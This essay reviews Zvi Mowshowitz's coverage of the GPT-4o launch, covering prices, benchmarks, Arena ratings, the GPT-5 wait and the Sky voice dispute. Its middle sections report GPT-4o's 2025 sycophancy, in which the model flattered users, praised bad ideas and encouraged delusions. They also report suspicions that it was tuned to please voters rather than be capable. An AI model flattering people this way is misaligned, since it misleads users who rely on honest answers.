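# Zvi Mowshowitz on the GPT-4o launch and Google I/O, May 2024

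## The two announcements, and the case for a faster, cheaper and free model

OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, announced the AI model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because OpenAI trained a single network on text, images and audio together. The next day, Google announced new versions of nearly all its AI products at its annual I/O conference. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, covered both events in one post, "GPT-4o My and Google I/O Day".

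His posts mix other people's reactions, many of them from Twitter, with his own commentary. Much of his writing on AI comes from a concern about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He also uses the products, and he writes most of this post from a customer's point of view. It came out in the week of the announcements, on 15 May at the earliest, since he mentions a family of medical models that Google unveiled the day after its conference.

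### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) describes a multimodal model, meaning one that handles more than one kind of data. GPT-4o accepts any mixture of text, audio, images and video and can produce text, audio and images. OpenAI claimed only that it matched GPT-4 Turbo, the company's previous flagship, on English text and code. It made larger claims about other languages, vision and, above all, speech.

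ChatGPT could already hold a spoken conversation, but it needed three models. The first turned the user's speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. Each handover added delay, and the first also lost information. If a user said "great" with a groan, the language model received only the word. It could not detect tone, background noise or a second speaker, and it could not laugh or sing in reply.

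GPT-4o handles speech from input to reply in one network, so the part that composes the answer receives the sound itself. OpenAI said the delay had averaged 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The new model could respond in as little as 232 milliseconds and averaged 320, about as long as a person takes to reply in conversation. That average is about one-seventeenth of the GPT-4 delay.

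Mowshowitz was pleased that the model no longer had to "play telephone with itself". He thought the user's tone of voice potentially far more important than the assistant's, because cadence and facial expression carry much more information than the words alone, and a model that picks them up can fit its answer to them. Translation could gain for the same reason: a system that goes straight from speech to speech can keep nuances that a written transcript loses. (The personality on show in the voice demonstrations was another matter, and he disliked it intensely.)

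On 13 May, OpenAI released only text and image input with text output, both in ChatGPT and in the API, the interface through which developers build a model into their own software. The new voice mode was to reach paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers as an early test version "in the coming weeks", and a small group of trusted partners would get audio and video through the API on a similar schedule. Image generation appeared only as samples. OpenAI said the remaining features still needed infrastructure, further training and safety work. The new voice had still not launched when Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT free just got a huge upgrade* reported that GPT-4o was widely available to free and paid accounts. Customers therefore could not yet check the latency figures, which were OpenAI's own measurements.

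### Speed, price and free access

Because of this gap between what was demonstrated and what was delivered, Mowshowitz began by ranking speed, price and free access above everything else in the announcement, and called the rest "potentially cool". Customers could check the speed and price that same afternoon.

Developers pay for these models by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word, with separate rates for what the model reads and what it writes. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, it charged $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at $5 and $15. If a firm feeds in a million tokens of customer letters and gets back 200,000 tokens of draft replies, it pays $16 with GPT-4 Turbo ($10 for reading and $6 for writing) and $8 with GPT-4o. The table shows the price of the same job on the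 neighbouring models.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $30.00 | $60.00 | $42.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $10.00 | $30.00 | $16.00 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | $5.00 | $15.00 | $8.00 |
| GPT-4o, later version | $2.50 | $10.00 | $4.50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.80 |

Mowshowitz pointed out that the saving was larger for many users outside the English-speaking world, because GPT-4o also splits their languages into fewer tokens. In OpenAI's sample, a short greeting went from 145 tokens to 33 in Gujarati and from 90 to 31 in Hindi, but only from 27 to 24 in English. At half the price per token, processing the Gujarati greeting cost about a ninth as much as before. One greeting per language is a small sample, but the direction of the change is hardly in doubt.

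OpenAI claimed that GPT-4o was twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo in the API. Mowshowitz thought this undersold the improvement. Based on a test Tim Spalding ran on his own software, he put the gain for developers at modestly more than double, and he found the gain in ChatGPT clearly larger. Other early users also found GPT-4o faster but agreed less on how much. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) found it notably faster than GPT-4 Turbo in *Hello GPT-4o*, a same-day post on his blog. In a small trial that Jack Ivers described in *A Quick Look at GPT-4o*, the model took 38 seconds to turn four photographs of recipes into structured text, compared with 63 for GPT-4 Turbo. Ivers called that roughly twice the speed, but it is nearer 1.7 times, and he timed a whole script, not only the model.

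Mowshowitz considered free access the biggest difference. People who did not pay for ChatGPT had been using GPT-3.5, a much weaker model. OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* that they would now get GPT-4o up to a limit that varied with demand, after which ChatGPT would switch them back to GPT-3.5. They would also get tools such as web search, data analysis and file uploads. Willison called it the first time OpenAI had directly given non-paying customers its best model, but GPT-3.5 had been its best model when ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. OpenAI put its best model behind a $20 monthly subscription only four months later, with GPT-4, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, and the May announcement partly reversed that.

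### How OpenAI could afford it

The price had halved, but Mowshowitz inferred that OpenAI's own costs had fallen by much more than half. He was agreeing with a Twitter user called Sully, though he would not commit to saying that costs had fallen by orders of magnitude. He reasoned that if OpenAI could serve the model this fast to this many people, many of whom paid nothing, each answer almost had to be far cheaper to produce than before.

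OpenAI's account fits this. The company said it had spent two years on efficiency "at every layer of the stack" and could now offer a GPT-4-level model much more broadly as a result. But it gave no cost figure, and the usage limit weakens the inference, because OpenAI could use it to cap spending on free users however much each answer cost. OpenAI later cut GPT-4o's price to $2.50 and $10, which could reflect quickly falling costs, competition from cheaper rivals, or both.

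Another explanation for making the model free was that a company may accept a loss to collect users' conversations. Mowshowitz granted this but replied that such a loss has to be survivable, "which before it was not". His reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the loss a company can survive depends on its investors as well as its costs. The cost of offering free users something of GPT-4's quality had fallen, but by OpenAI's own prices, GPT-4o was ten times as expensive as GPT-3.5, the model it replaced for free users. If costs were anywhere near in line with prices, a free message became more expensive to provide in May 2024.

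Competition may also explain why OpenAI made the model cheaper and free. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, left open whether OpenAI was worried about rivals or had made a huge cut in its internal costs. Strange Loop Canon's *How do you compete in providing intelligence?* treated the launch date, one day before Google's conference, as plainly deliberate. Competitive motives are compatible with the fall in costs that Mowshowitz inferred. Advertising has since given OpenAI another reason to keep free users. In 2026 the company reported that an advertising trial had reached annualized revenue of more than $100 million in under six weeks.

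### Progress without a smarter model

Mowshowitz calls the everyday practical usefulness of AI its "mundane utility", as distinct from gains in its core intelligence. GPT-4o offered a lot of mundane utility and, by most accounts, little gain in intelligence, so he welcomed it as "the kind of AI progress I can get behind". The existential danger that worries him grows as models become smarter, while much of the benefit to ordinary people depends on things like speed, price and being able to talk to the model. An upgrade that improves these without making the model much smarter gives people more of what they want with very little added risk.

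He also used it to answer sceptics who dismissed AI as not very useful. He argued that products would keep improving for some time even if core capabilities stopped advancing, because companies had barely begun to exploit the models they already had, so the sceptics were judging AI by an unfinished product.

Several of the people he quotes agreed with him on the facts but differed over how much they mattered. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, compared the launch to ChatGPT's because of the leap in user experience, not the underlying capabilities. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, was impressed by the lower cost and the incremental improvements, which he said matter a lot in practice. Saman Farid saw "bells and whistles" that brought artificial general intelligence no closer, which someone with Mowshowitz's worries might almost count in the launch's favor.

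Usefulness and capability are harder to separate than this suggests. At half the price, a developer can have a program attempt a task twice as often, or work through twice as many steps, for the same money. That can produce results that were previously out of reach, even though the model is no smarter. Techniques that make one model cheap to run may also help to build the next. Mowshowitz partly concedes this later in the post, where he counts the gains in speed and cost as evidence against a long stall in core intelligence. He also expects people to hand control of their computers to AI systems, and a cheap, pleasant assistant would presumably speed that up. He was mostly unworried about GPT-4o, and none of this makes the model itself dangerous, but "more useful but no smarter" describes this single release better than the direction of progress.

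Usefulness also depended on intelligence more than the contrast suggests. Writing about GPT-Live, a later OpenAI voice model, Willison said he had mostly stopped using the previous voice mode because its GPT-4o-era model had become too old and weak to be much help with brainstorming. GPT-Live passes harder questions to a stronger model, GPT-5.5 at launch, in the background while it continues the conversation.

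### Free access and public perceptions

Mowshowitz predicted that public perceptions were "about to change quite a lot" now that a GPT-4-level model was the free default, but he gave no date or way to measure the change. The prediction is plausible because most people had formed their idea of AI from GPT-3.5. The Algorithmic Bridge also observed that free users never grasped how much better GPT-4 was.

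The available figures are user counts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put ChatGPT's weekly users in 2023 at 100 million, according to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). At the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI still said only "more than a hundred million". The number then rose to 500 million at the end of March 2025, 700 million that August and 800 million in October, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. It passed 900 million in late February 2026, according to CTV News. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026), OpenAI referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may cover more than ChatGPT.

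Nearly all the growth came after the free upgrade, as one would expect if he was right. But the upgrade may not have caused it, because OpenAI also released a string of stronger models over the same two years and added many features to ChatGPT. Free access was also not the only influence on growth. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reported that the company had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and CTV News cited stiffer competition as a reason for the delay.

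Better user data still would not test Mowshowitz's prediction, because it was about what people think of AI, and a person can use ChatGPT every week without thinking better of AI. A proper test would have asked free users for their opinion of AI before and after May 2024. OpenAI's user numbers do support his premise that the free default matters. In 2026 the company reported more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users, so the great majority know ChatGPT through whatever model OpenAI offers for free.

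## GPT-4o's test scores, its Arena rating and the wait for GPT-5

GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo on OpenAI's own tests. People preferred it by a wider margin in blind comparisons of the two models' answers. Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI might have won some of those votes by making the model more pleasing rather than more capable.

### The launch benchmarks

OpenAI had claimed only that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on text and code, but to Mowshowitz the published results looked "mostly considerably better" than that. The scores below come from *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public testing code, and OpenAI gave both models the same short instruction.

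| Test | Subject | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions across many academic subjects | 87.2 | 86.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 49.9 | 49.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 91.0 | 88.2 |
| MGSM | School mathematics in several languages | 89.9 | 89.6 |
| DROP | Reasoning about a passage of text | 83.7 | 86.0 |

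After looking at the individual scores, Mowshowitz called GPT-4o an improvement, "although not a huge one". He thought its lower DROP score meant that the older model's result had been an outlier. OpenAI's figures support this, since the two previous versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored only 83.2 and 81.5.

Differences this small also depend on how the tester words the instructions. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Education level interpretation of Gpt-4o's benchmarks*, lists the scores from launch, including 53.6 on GPQA. GPT-4o scored 49.9 with the plainer instruction in simple-evals. That drop of 3.7 points is six times the gap between the two models.

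Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. Its *GPT-4o (May 2024)* page lists the model at 128 and GPT-4 Turbo at 126. That two-point lead put GPT-4o first among the 56 models Epoch tracked at the time.

### The Arena rating

Mowshowitz considered Arena the most telling benchmark. On this public site, then run by the research group LMSYS, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMSYS turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. If d is the gap in points, then:

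expected win rate = 1/(1+10^(-d/400))

If two models have the same rating, each should win half the time against the other. LMSYS originally adjusted the ratings after every vote. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), it announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the ratings at once to the full record of votes. The formula for the win rate stayed the same.

OpenAI had entered GPT-4o in Arena before the launch under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". On 13 May, William Fedus, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on Twitter that its rating was about 1310, nearly 60 points above GPT-4 Turbo. Under the rating formula, that lead means GPT-4o should win about 58% of votes against the older model. Fedus put the lead at about 100 points on harder prompts, particularly coding, which implies a 64% win rate.

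Mowshowitz compared the overall gap to the one between Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model, and the mid-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. He thought this placed GPT-4o "somewhat more than a full next level up" from the other top models, at perhaps "4.25" on a scale where GPT-4 is 4. He called the Arena result "suspiciously good" because the benchmarks suggested a much smaller improvement.

The first figure turned out to be too high, which explains part of the puzzle. In *List of fresh gpt-4o benchmarks, please add*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user soon pointed to a "huge drop" from the score in OpenAI's tweet. Coagulopath's *The Fate of GPT-4o*, a blog post from later in the model's life, gives this first version a rating of 1285. If GPT-4 Turbo's rating had not moved, the lead would have shrunk to just over 30 points, or a 55% win rate.

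### Two ways to get the same rating

An Elo gap doesn't show why voters preferred a model. Suppose that 70% of the questions on Arena are so easy that both models answer them perfectly and each gets half the votes. If the new model wins 80% of the rest, it wins 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 59% overall, which corresponds to a gap of about 63 points. A model that was no more capable than its rival would have the same gap if its slightly more appealing style won it 59% of the votes on every kind of question.

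Fedus argued that the difficulty of the prompts limits the rating, because no model can win much more than half the votes on a prompt like "what's up". In the example above, even a model that won every hard question would get only 65% of the votes, a lead of about 108 points. If so, GPT-4o could be further ahead than its rating suggested. Mowshowitz partly agreed. He expected people to ask harder questions as models improved, which makes Arena less limited than a fixed test, but he thought that many of the questions people want to ask are not hard.

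Mowshowitz himself suspected Goodharting, which means optimizing a measure until it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' yes-or-no feedback, he argued, the model would "seem stronger than it is", because it would have learned to tell people what they want to hear. That would explain why it did so much better on Arena than on automated tests.

LMSYS's data on prompt difficulty help a little in choosing between these accounts. In *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), LMSYS scored a million prompts against seven criteria and found that about 20% met at least six. If GPT-4o won 64% of votes on those prompts and tied on the rest, it would have won only about 53% overall. To reach 58%, it also had to win about 57% of votes on the easier prompts. This calculation is rough, since Fedus and LMSYS may have defined "hard" differently,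 but it suggests that GPT-4o's advantage extended to questions where capability should matter less, as one would expect if style played a part.

Style probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's Arena lead. LMSYS found in *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) that Llama 3 won less often against the strongest models as prompts became harder, as one would expect of a model that was more likeable than capable. GPT-4o's lead instead grew on harder prompts. However, Nathan Lambert mentioned in Interconnects some "mumblings" that OpenAI had gamed the coding category, though he gave no evidence. And when a GPT-4 model replaced the human voters on 500 hard prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.668, below GPT-4 Turbo's 0.685, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page. This result is not conclusive either, because a GPT-4 judge may favor answers that resemble its own.

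### Where GPT-4o got worse

Mowshowitz also collected examples of GPT-4o doing worse than its predecessors. The clearest involved altered riddles. In a well-known puzzle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Riley Goodside, who is known for his experiments with prompts, changed the puzzle so that the surgeon was the boy's father, which leaves nothing to explain. GPT-4o still answered that the surgeon was the mother. Mowshowitz concluded that it had learned the answer without learning why it was true. The researcher known as Davidad found similar failures with other simplified riddles, and said the weakness was specific to GPT-4o because other models passed.

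This failure is slight evidence that OpenAI did not game the tests. Mowshowitz was glad to see it, because a company that tuned its model to pass famous tests would have fixed its answers to the famous riddles.

He also noticed himself that GPT-4o often answered a new question and then answered the previous one again. Several people blamed ChatGPT's memory feature. He disagreed because that feature carries information between conversations, not within one, and had not changed when the new model arrived.

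The most worrying report for businesses came from Sully, the Twitter user whose argument about OpenAI's costs Mowshowitz had endorsed. Sully spent an hour trying variations of one prompt on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo passed all 50 attempts, while GPT-4o failed about 35. Another user replied that Sully had probably written the prompts to suit GPT-4 Turbo and should adjust them for the new model. Sully agreed and was already rewriting them, but said GPT-4o still felt "a lot dumber" and needed far more specific instructions.

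The reply is a good one, because developers refine a prompt until it works on the model they have, which puts any successor at a disadvantage. Such setbacks are also common. Microsoft's *Eureka: Evaluating and Understanding Large Foundation Models* (2024) compared GPT-4o with earlier GPT-4 models, and newer Claude and Llama models with older ones. In each family, the newer model failed some questions that the older one had answered correctly. Mowshowitz expected some setbacks from a new model. He worried that OpenAI had knowingly accepted those in GPT-4o in exchange for a higher Arena score, but none of his examples could show that.

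### What later versions revealed

Better evidence came from attempts to separate style from substance. In *Does style matter?* (2024), published that August, LMSYS added the length and formatting of each answer to its statistical model to estimate their effect on votes and remove it from the ratings. GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI had released in July, fell well down the list, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMSYS did not name the May version of GPT-4o among the models that had benefited most from style.

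That is mildly reassuring, but a flattering answer can be short and plain. In 2025, Arena tried to correct for positive tone and emojis, but its *Sentiment Control* post warned that cheerful answers might also tend to be better, which would make it hard to separate the effect of tone from that of quality. Voters also misjudge answers in other ways. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked people to judge deliberately flawed answers and found that they rated those with factual errors above those that were too short or ungrammatical.

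OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o, and the signs of Goodharting are much stronger in the later versions. Its Arena rating reached 1314 in August 2024, according to Tom's Guide, and 1360 for the November version, according to Coagulopath. But in OpenAI's own results, the November version did worse than the May version on six of seven tests. Its score fell from 76.6 to 68.5 on MATH and from 49.9 to 46.0 on GPQA. Controlling for style lowered the November version's Arena rating by about 50 points. Coagulopath blamed "aggressive human preference-hacking" but overstated how much voters preferred the new version, giving a win rate of 70% when a gap of 75 points means 61%.

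Mowshowitz lost some confidence in Arena over the same period. In *AI #91*, from November 2024, he wrote that Arena was no longer his primary metric because its rankings had obvious mistakes, such as placing Claude Sonnet too low. He still thought it was "measuring something real".

Arena's credibility suffered more in April 2025. Meta had reached a high position with a version of Llama 4 tuned for human preference, which was not the version it released. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Later that month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues accused Arena of favoring large companies. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best result tends to get an inflated score, because some variants do well by luck. The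 researchers also argued that Arena gave large companies far more of its data, which those companies could use for training.

Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors and a flawed simulation, that any developer could test models before release, and that it published scores only for models that developers later released. Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, which makes competing models. Those models did not rank highly, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report on the dispute. That is a reason to check the paper's figures, but Arena did not deny that private testing took place.

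OpenAI had also tested several anonymous chatbots on Arena before launching GPT-4o. Interconnects noted that two of them split text into tokens differently, so they were not copies of one model. Choosing the best of a handful would inflate a score much less than choosing the best of 27, but it could still account for some of the fall from 1310.

The episode that best fits Mowshowitz's suspicion began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o conspicuously sycophantic. It flattered users, praised bad ideas and encouraged people's delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Automated tests and a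 trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Mowshowitz wrote three posts about GPT-4o's sycophancy. In *GPT-4o Is An Absurd Sycophant*, he attributed it to optimizing for engagement and the approval of ordinary users, which he compared to how TikTok and YouTube choose what to show people. In *GPT-4o Responds to Negative Feedback*, he considered OpenAI's first explanation flimsy, and in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he welcomed the fuller one.

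He had described almost exactly this mechanism a year earlier. But OpenAI said it added the thumbs-up signal in the 2025 update, which is evidence that it had not trained the May 2024 version in the same way. All versions of GPT-4o learned from human preferences in some form, so a milder tendency to please was probably there from the start, and users were already complaining about needless praise. The May version also made modest gains on tests where a more pleasing style could not raise the score. Its Arena lead most likely reflected a small increase in capability, a more popular style and an inflated early figure, though nobody outside OpenAI can determine how much each contributed.

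### Gary Marcus and the missing GPT-5

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, argued in *GPT-4o hot take* that OpenAI would have shown GPT-5 if it had it. GPT-4 was then 14 months old, and as Marcus read the benchmarks, GPT-4o was not much better than GPT-4 Turbo, which was not hugely better than GPT-4. He inferred that OpenAI had turned to new features because it did not know how to make the next large advance. He wrote that each day without a GPT-5-level model from any well-funded company was evidence that "we may have reached a phase of diminishing returns".

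Mowshowitz agreed that each such day was evidence but thought that 14 months of it didn't add up to much. He would change his view "very little" before about 18 months, in September 2024, and by a lot only from about 24 months, in March 2025. After three years he would presume a serious problem. He was waiting for a "5-level model", his shorthand for one as far above GPT-4 as people expected GPT-5 to be.

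The absence of GPT-5 can be weak evidence of an obstacle at first and much stronger evidence later, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI developers have hit a serious obstacle, in which case GPT-5 will not appear. Suppose also that without an obstacle, the chance of still having no GPT-5 is 90% at month 14, 40% at month 24 and 5% at month 36. If GPT-5 has still not appeared, the probability of an obstacle rises from 20% to 22% at month 14, 38% at month 24 and 83% at month 36. Marcus and Mowshowitz disagreed about how long a successor should normally take. The historical record favored Mowshowitz, because GPT-4 had come almost three years after GPT-3.

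He also pointed out that OpenAI might have a finished model and not release it. It would need months of further training and safety testing, as GPT-4 had. It would also be slow and expensive to run, and would compete with GPT-4o for the same computers, while rivals could use its answers to train their own models. A cheaper and faster GPT-4o might simply have been the better business. (He conceded that OpenAI's focus on practical features made a long stall somewhat more likely.)

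OpenAI's next major releases can be set against his schedule:

| Model | Release | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 18 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 21 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 29 |

Whether the 5-level model came early or late depends on which model counts as one. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it scored 75.7 on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, compared with 49.9 for GPT-4o. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, was only slightly higher than GPT-4o's, at 42.6 to 39.0. GPT-4.5 did much better than o1 on SimpleQA, at 62.5, but worse on GPQA, at 69.5. It was the kind of model Mowshowitz had described as a poor business proposition. OpenAI charged developers 15 times GPT-4o's launch price for input and withdrew it from the API within five months.

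Mowshowitz's schedule held up better than Marcus's suspicion, whether or not o1 counts. If it does, readers had no reason to make even a moderate update, because the preview arrived almost exactly at the 18-month mark. The case for counting it is good in mathematics and science but weak elsewhere. If only GPT-5 counts, readers should have started to worry in March 2025 and stopped in August, seven months before Mowshowitz would have presumed a serious problem.

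Marcus did not see GPT-5 as a refutation. He wrote in *GPT 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that users were posting "the usual ridiculous errors" within hours, and that many considered the model a major letdown. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, found it only marginally better than earlier models at some tasks and worse at others. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, another sign of how far users' affection can diverge from test scores. A contributor to *Notes and updates on GPT 5*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, took GPT-5 as proof that OpenAI had tried and failed to build something much larger. Another replied that OpenAI had better models it had not released and did not yet have the computers for a much larger one, which is close to what Mowshowitz had said about the delay in 2024.

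GPT-5 disappointed people partly because they compared it with models that were a few months old, whereas Mowshowitz had asked how far it would surpass GPT-4. Marcus was right about one method, since GPT-4.5 suggested that OpenAI could no longer outdo its own reasoning models just by making models larger. But his broader worry was about progress itself, which sped up. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* data put the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at about 122, so the index rose by roughly 6 points in the 11 months before GPT-4o. It has risen by 45 points in the 31 months since, to 173 for the best model in December 2026.

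GPT-4o now ranks 169th of the 248 models that Epoch AI tracks. The best GPQA score is 97%, compared with GPT-4o's 49% on the same version of the test. Another measure estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. That length is about 9 minutes for GPT-4o and more than 17 hours for the current leader.

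## The voice demonstrations, the film Her and the safety of GPT-4o

OpenAI built its launch around demonstrations of spoken conversations, a feature customers could not yet use. Mowshowitz went through more than a dozen of them. He admired the technology but winced at many of its responses.

### Four demonstrations

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, showed GPT-4o interpreting between two languages in real time. Mowshowitz thought it worked well, especially because the delay was short. But nobody said anything hard to translate, and he couldn't tell whether it was better than existing tools. Translation was also the only use he saw an OpenAI employee recommend from experience. Lilian Weng, who worked on safety, had used a similar function to talk to a sushi chef in Japan, though she found that background noise or a laugh could interrupt the voice.

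In another video, a user held up a phone so the model could watch the street for a taxi. Mowshowitz loved this idea, which would obviously help blind people and might suit anyone who would rather not keep watch. He liked the compliment that followed, "great job hailing that taxi", less. He found many of the other camera demonstrations pointless, because the model told users what they could already see.

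Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set up two phones to talk to each other. One copy of GPT-4o could see through its phone's camera, and the other asked it about the scene. The two copies ended up more or less singing. Mowshowitz complained of "cringey extra chatter" and planned to remove it with custom instructions, preferences that a user writes once and ChatGPT applies to every conversation.

The mathematics lesson caused the most disagreement. Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy, sat with his son Imran while GPT-4o helped Imran with a triangle question. The economics writer Noah Smith said "we invented the illustrated primer", the interactive book that educates a girl in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, saw no reason why every child in the world shouldn't have an AI tutor.

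Benjamin Riley, who writes about education, went through the same video step by step. At the start, GPT-4o seemed confused by the problem, and Khan cut it off to explain what he wanted. GPT-4o then interrupted Imran while he appeared to be working out what a hypotenuse was. It correctly said "angle alpha", but it also said "side alpha", which was wrong, and "sine alpha", which was roughly right but confusing next to the other two. It made these mistakes on a routine calculation, with a single pupil whose father is one of the country's leading educators.

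Mowshowitz also thought that Imran was lost, or pretending to be. A good tutor would have noticed, but GPT-4o let him mumble through and praised him. Mowshowitz called the lesson "full easy mode", because a willing pupil with a teacher beside him hardly needs AI. His reading is more convincing than Smith's. The children who would gain most from Levie's tutor are those without such a teacher, and the video doesn't show how GPT-4o would handle them. Mowshowitz still thought tutoring was a great use of AI in principle and was happy to let his own children try it.

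### The forced cheerfulness

Mowshowitz considered GPT-4o's ability to hear how a person speaks a large advance, but the way it spoke filled him "with rage". It gushed, sounded falsely amused and chuckled at a father's joke. He compared it to Californian enthusiasm multiplied by ten, with no possibility of sincerity. He took his anger as a sign of progress, since earlier voice assistants had worked too badly for their personality to matter. The chatter also wasted the listener's time.

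Jim Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia, found the assistant lively and "even a bit flirty". He saw this as part of a strategy by OpenAI to move into the market of Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions. Mowshowitz replied that the assistant was flirty only in a sterile way, because OpenAI's content restrictions kept the conversation from ever leading anywhere.

Mowshowitz presumed that OpenAI had made the assistant so cheerful because people prefer it, because it raises Arena scores or because it makes for better publicity. A week later, in *AI #65*, he repeated his suspicion that OpenAI had tuned the model to win in Arena. That could explain flattery in written answers, but it explains the voice less well, because Arena's voters compared only text.

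OpenAI had also designed ChatGPT's personality, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, developed it with a film director the company had hired. For example, they prepared a kind refusal for users who asked ChatGPT to be their girlfriend. Mowshowitz hoped custom instructions would fix the tone for him but expected the vast majority of people would never use them.

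### The comparison with *Her*

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an AI assistant voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Sam Altman had called it his favorite film, and on the day of the launch he posted the single word "her" on Twitter. Mowshowitz says he did so right before the presentation, while The Japan Times (2024) says it was during the demonstration.

Some commentators wondered why a company would want the comparison. Interconnects described the film as "an artful warning" about what an ever-present AI partner could do to human identity. The AI researcher Daniel Eth thought the film showed neither a utopia nor a dystopia, and reported that GPT-4o's answer matched his view. Mowshowitz sided with the doubters in *AI #64*, where he joked that the film's title was "Are we sure about building this Her thing, seems questionable?" The plot supports both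 readings, since Samantha, the AI, makes the man happier and harms nobody, but also loves hundreds of other people and eventually leaves him.

### The voice called Sky

GPT-4o spoke in the demonstrations with a voice called Sky, one of five that ChatGPT offered, and many listeners thought it sounded like Johansson. OpenAI suspended Sky on 19 May and said the voice belonged to "a different professional actress using her own natural speaking voice".

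Johansson published a statement the next day. Altman had asked her in September 2023 to be the voice of ChatGPT and told her that people would find her voice comforting, but she declined for personal reasons. Two days before the demonstration, he asked her agent whether she would reconsider, but OpenAI presented the system before they could talk. She said she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" at the likeness, and her lawyers wrote to OpenAI twice to ask how it had made the voice. In a statement to Fortune (2024), Altman said that OpenAI had never intended Sky to resemble Johansson and had cast Sky's voice actress before contacting her. He apologized for not communicating better.

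In *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson*, Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of "lying its ass off". Altman had wanted Johansson because of *Her*, she had refused, and OpenAI had then used a voice that most people thought sounded like hers. Altman had advertised the connection while his colleagues denied that it was intentional. OpenAI also couldn't claim to be unaware of the resemblance, because the journalist Nitasha Tiku had told one of its executives in September 2023 that Sky sounded like Johansson.

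Mowshowitz got two parts of this sequence wrong. He wrote that OpenAI went ahead "two days after being turned down again", but Johansson refused only once and had not answered the second request. He also described Sky as a voice created for GPT-4o and launched in May 2024, although he cited Tiku's account of hearing it eight months earlier. The casting dates in the table come from the Washington Post's investigation, as quoted in the AI Incident Database's copy of *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show* (2024) and Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Shows Records and Plays Recordings for Washington Post* (2024).

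| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI issues a casting call for ChatGPT's voices |
| June 2023 | OpenAI hires the actress behind Sky |
| September 2023 | Altman asks Johansson to voice ChatGPT, and she declines |
| September 2023 | OpenAI releases Sky and four other voices |
| 29 March 2024 | OpenAI publishes its position on synthetic voices |
| 11 May 2024 | Altman asks Johansson's agent whether she will reconsider |
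| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI demonstrates GPT-4o with Sky, and Altman posts "her" |
| 19 May 2024 | OpenAI suspends Sky |

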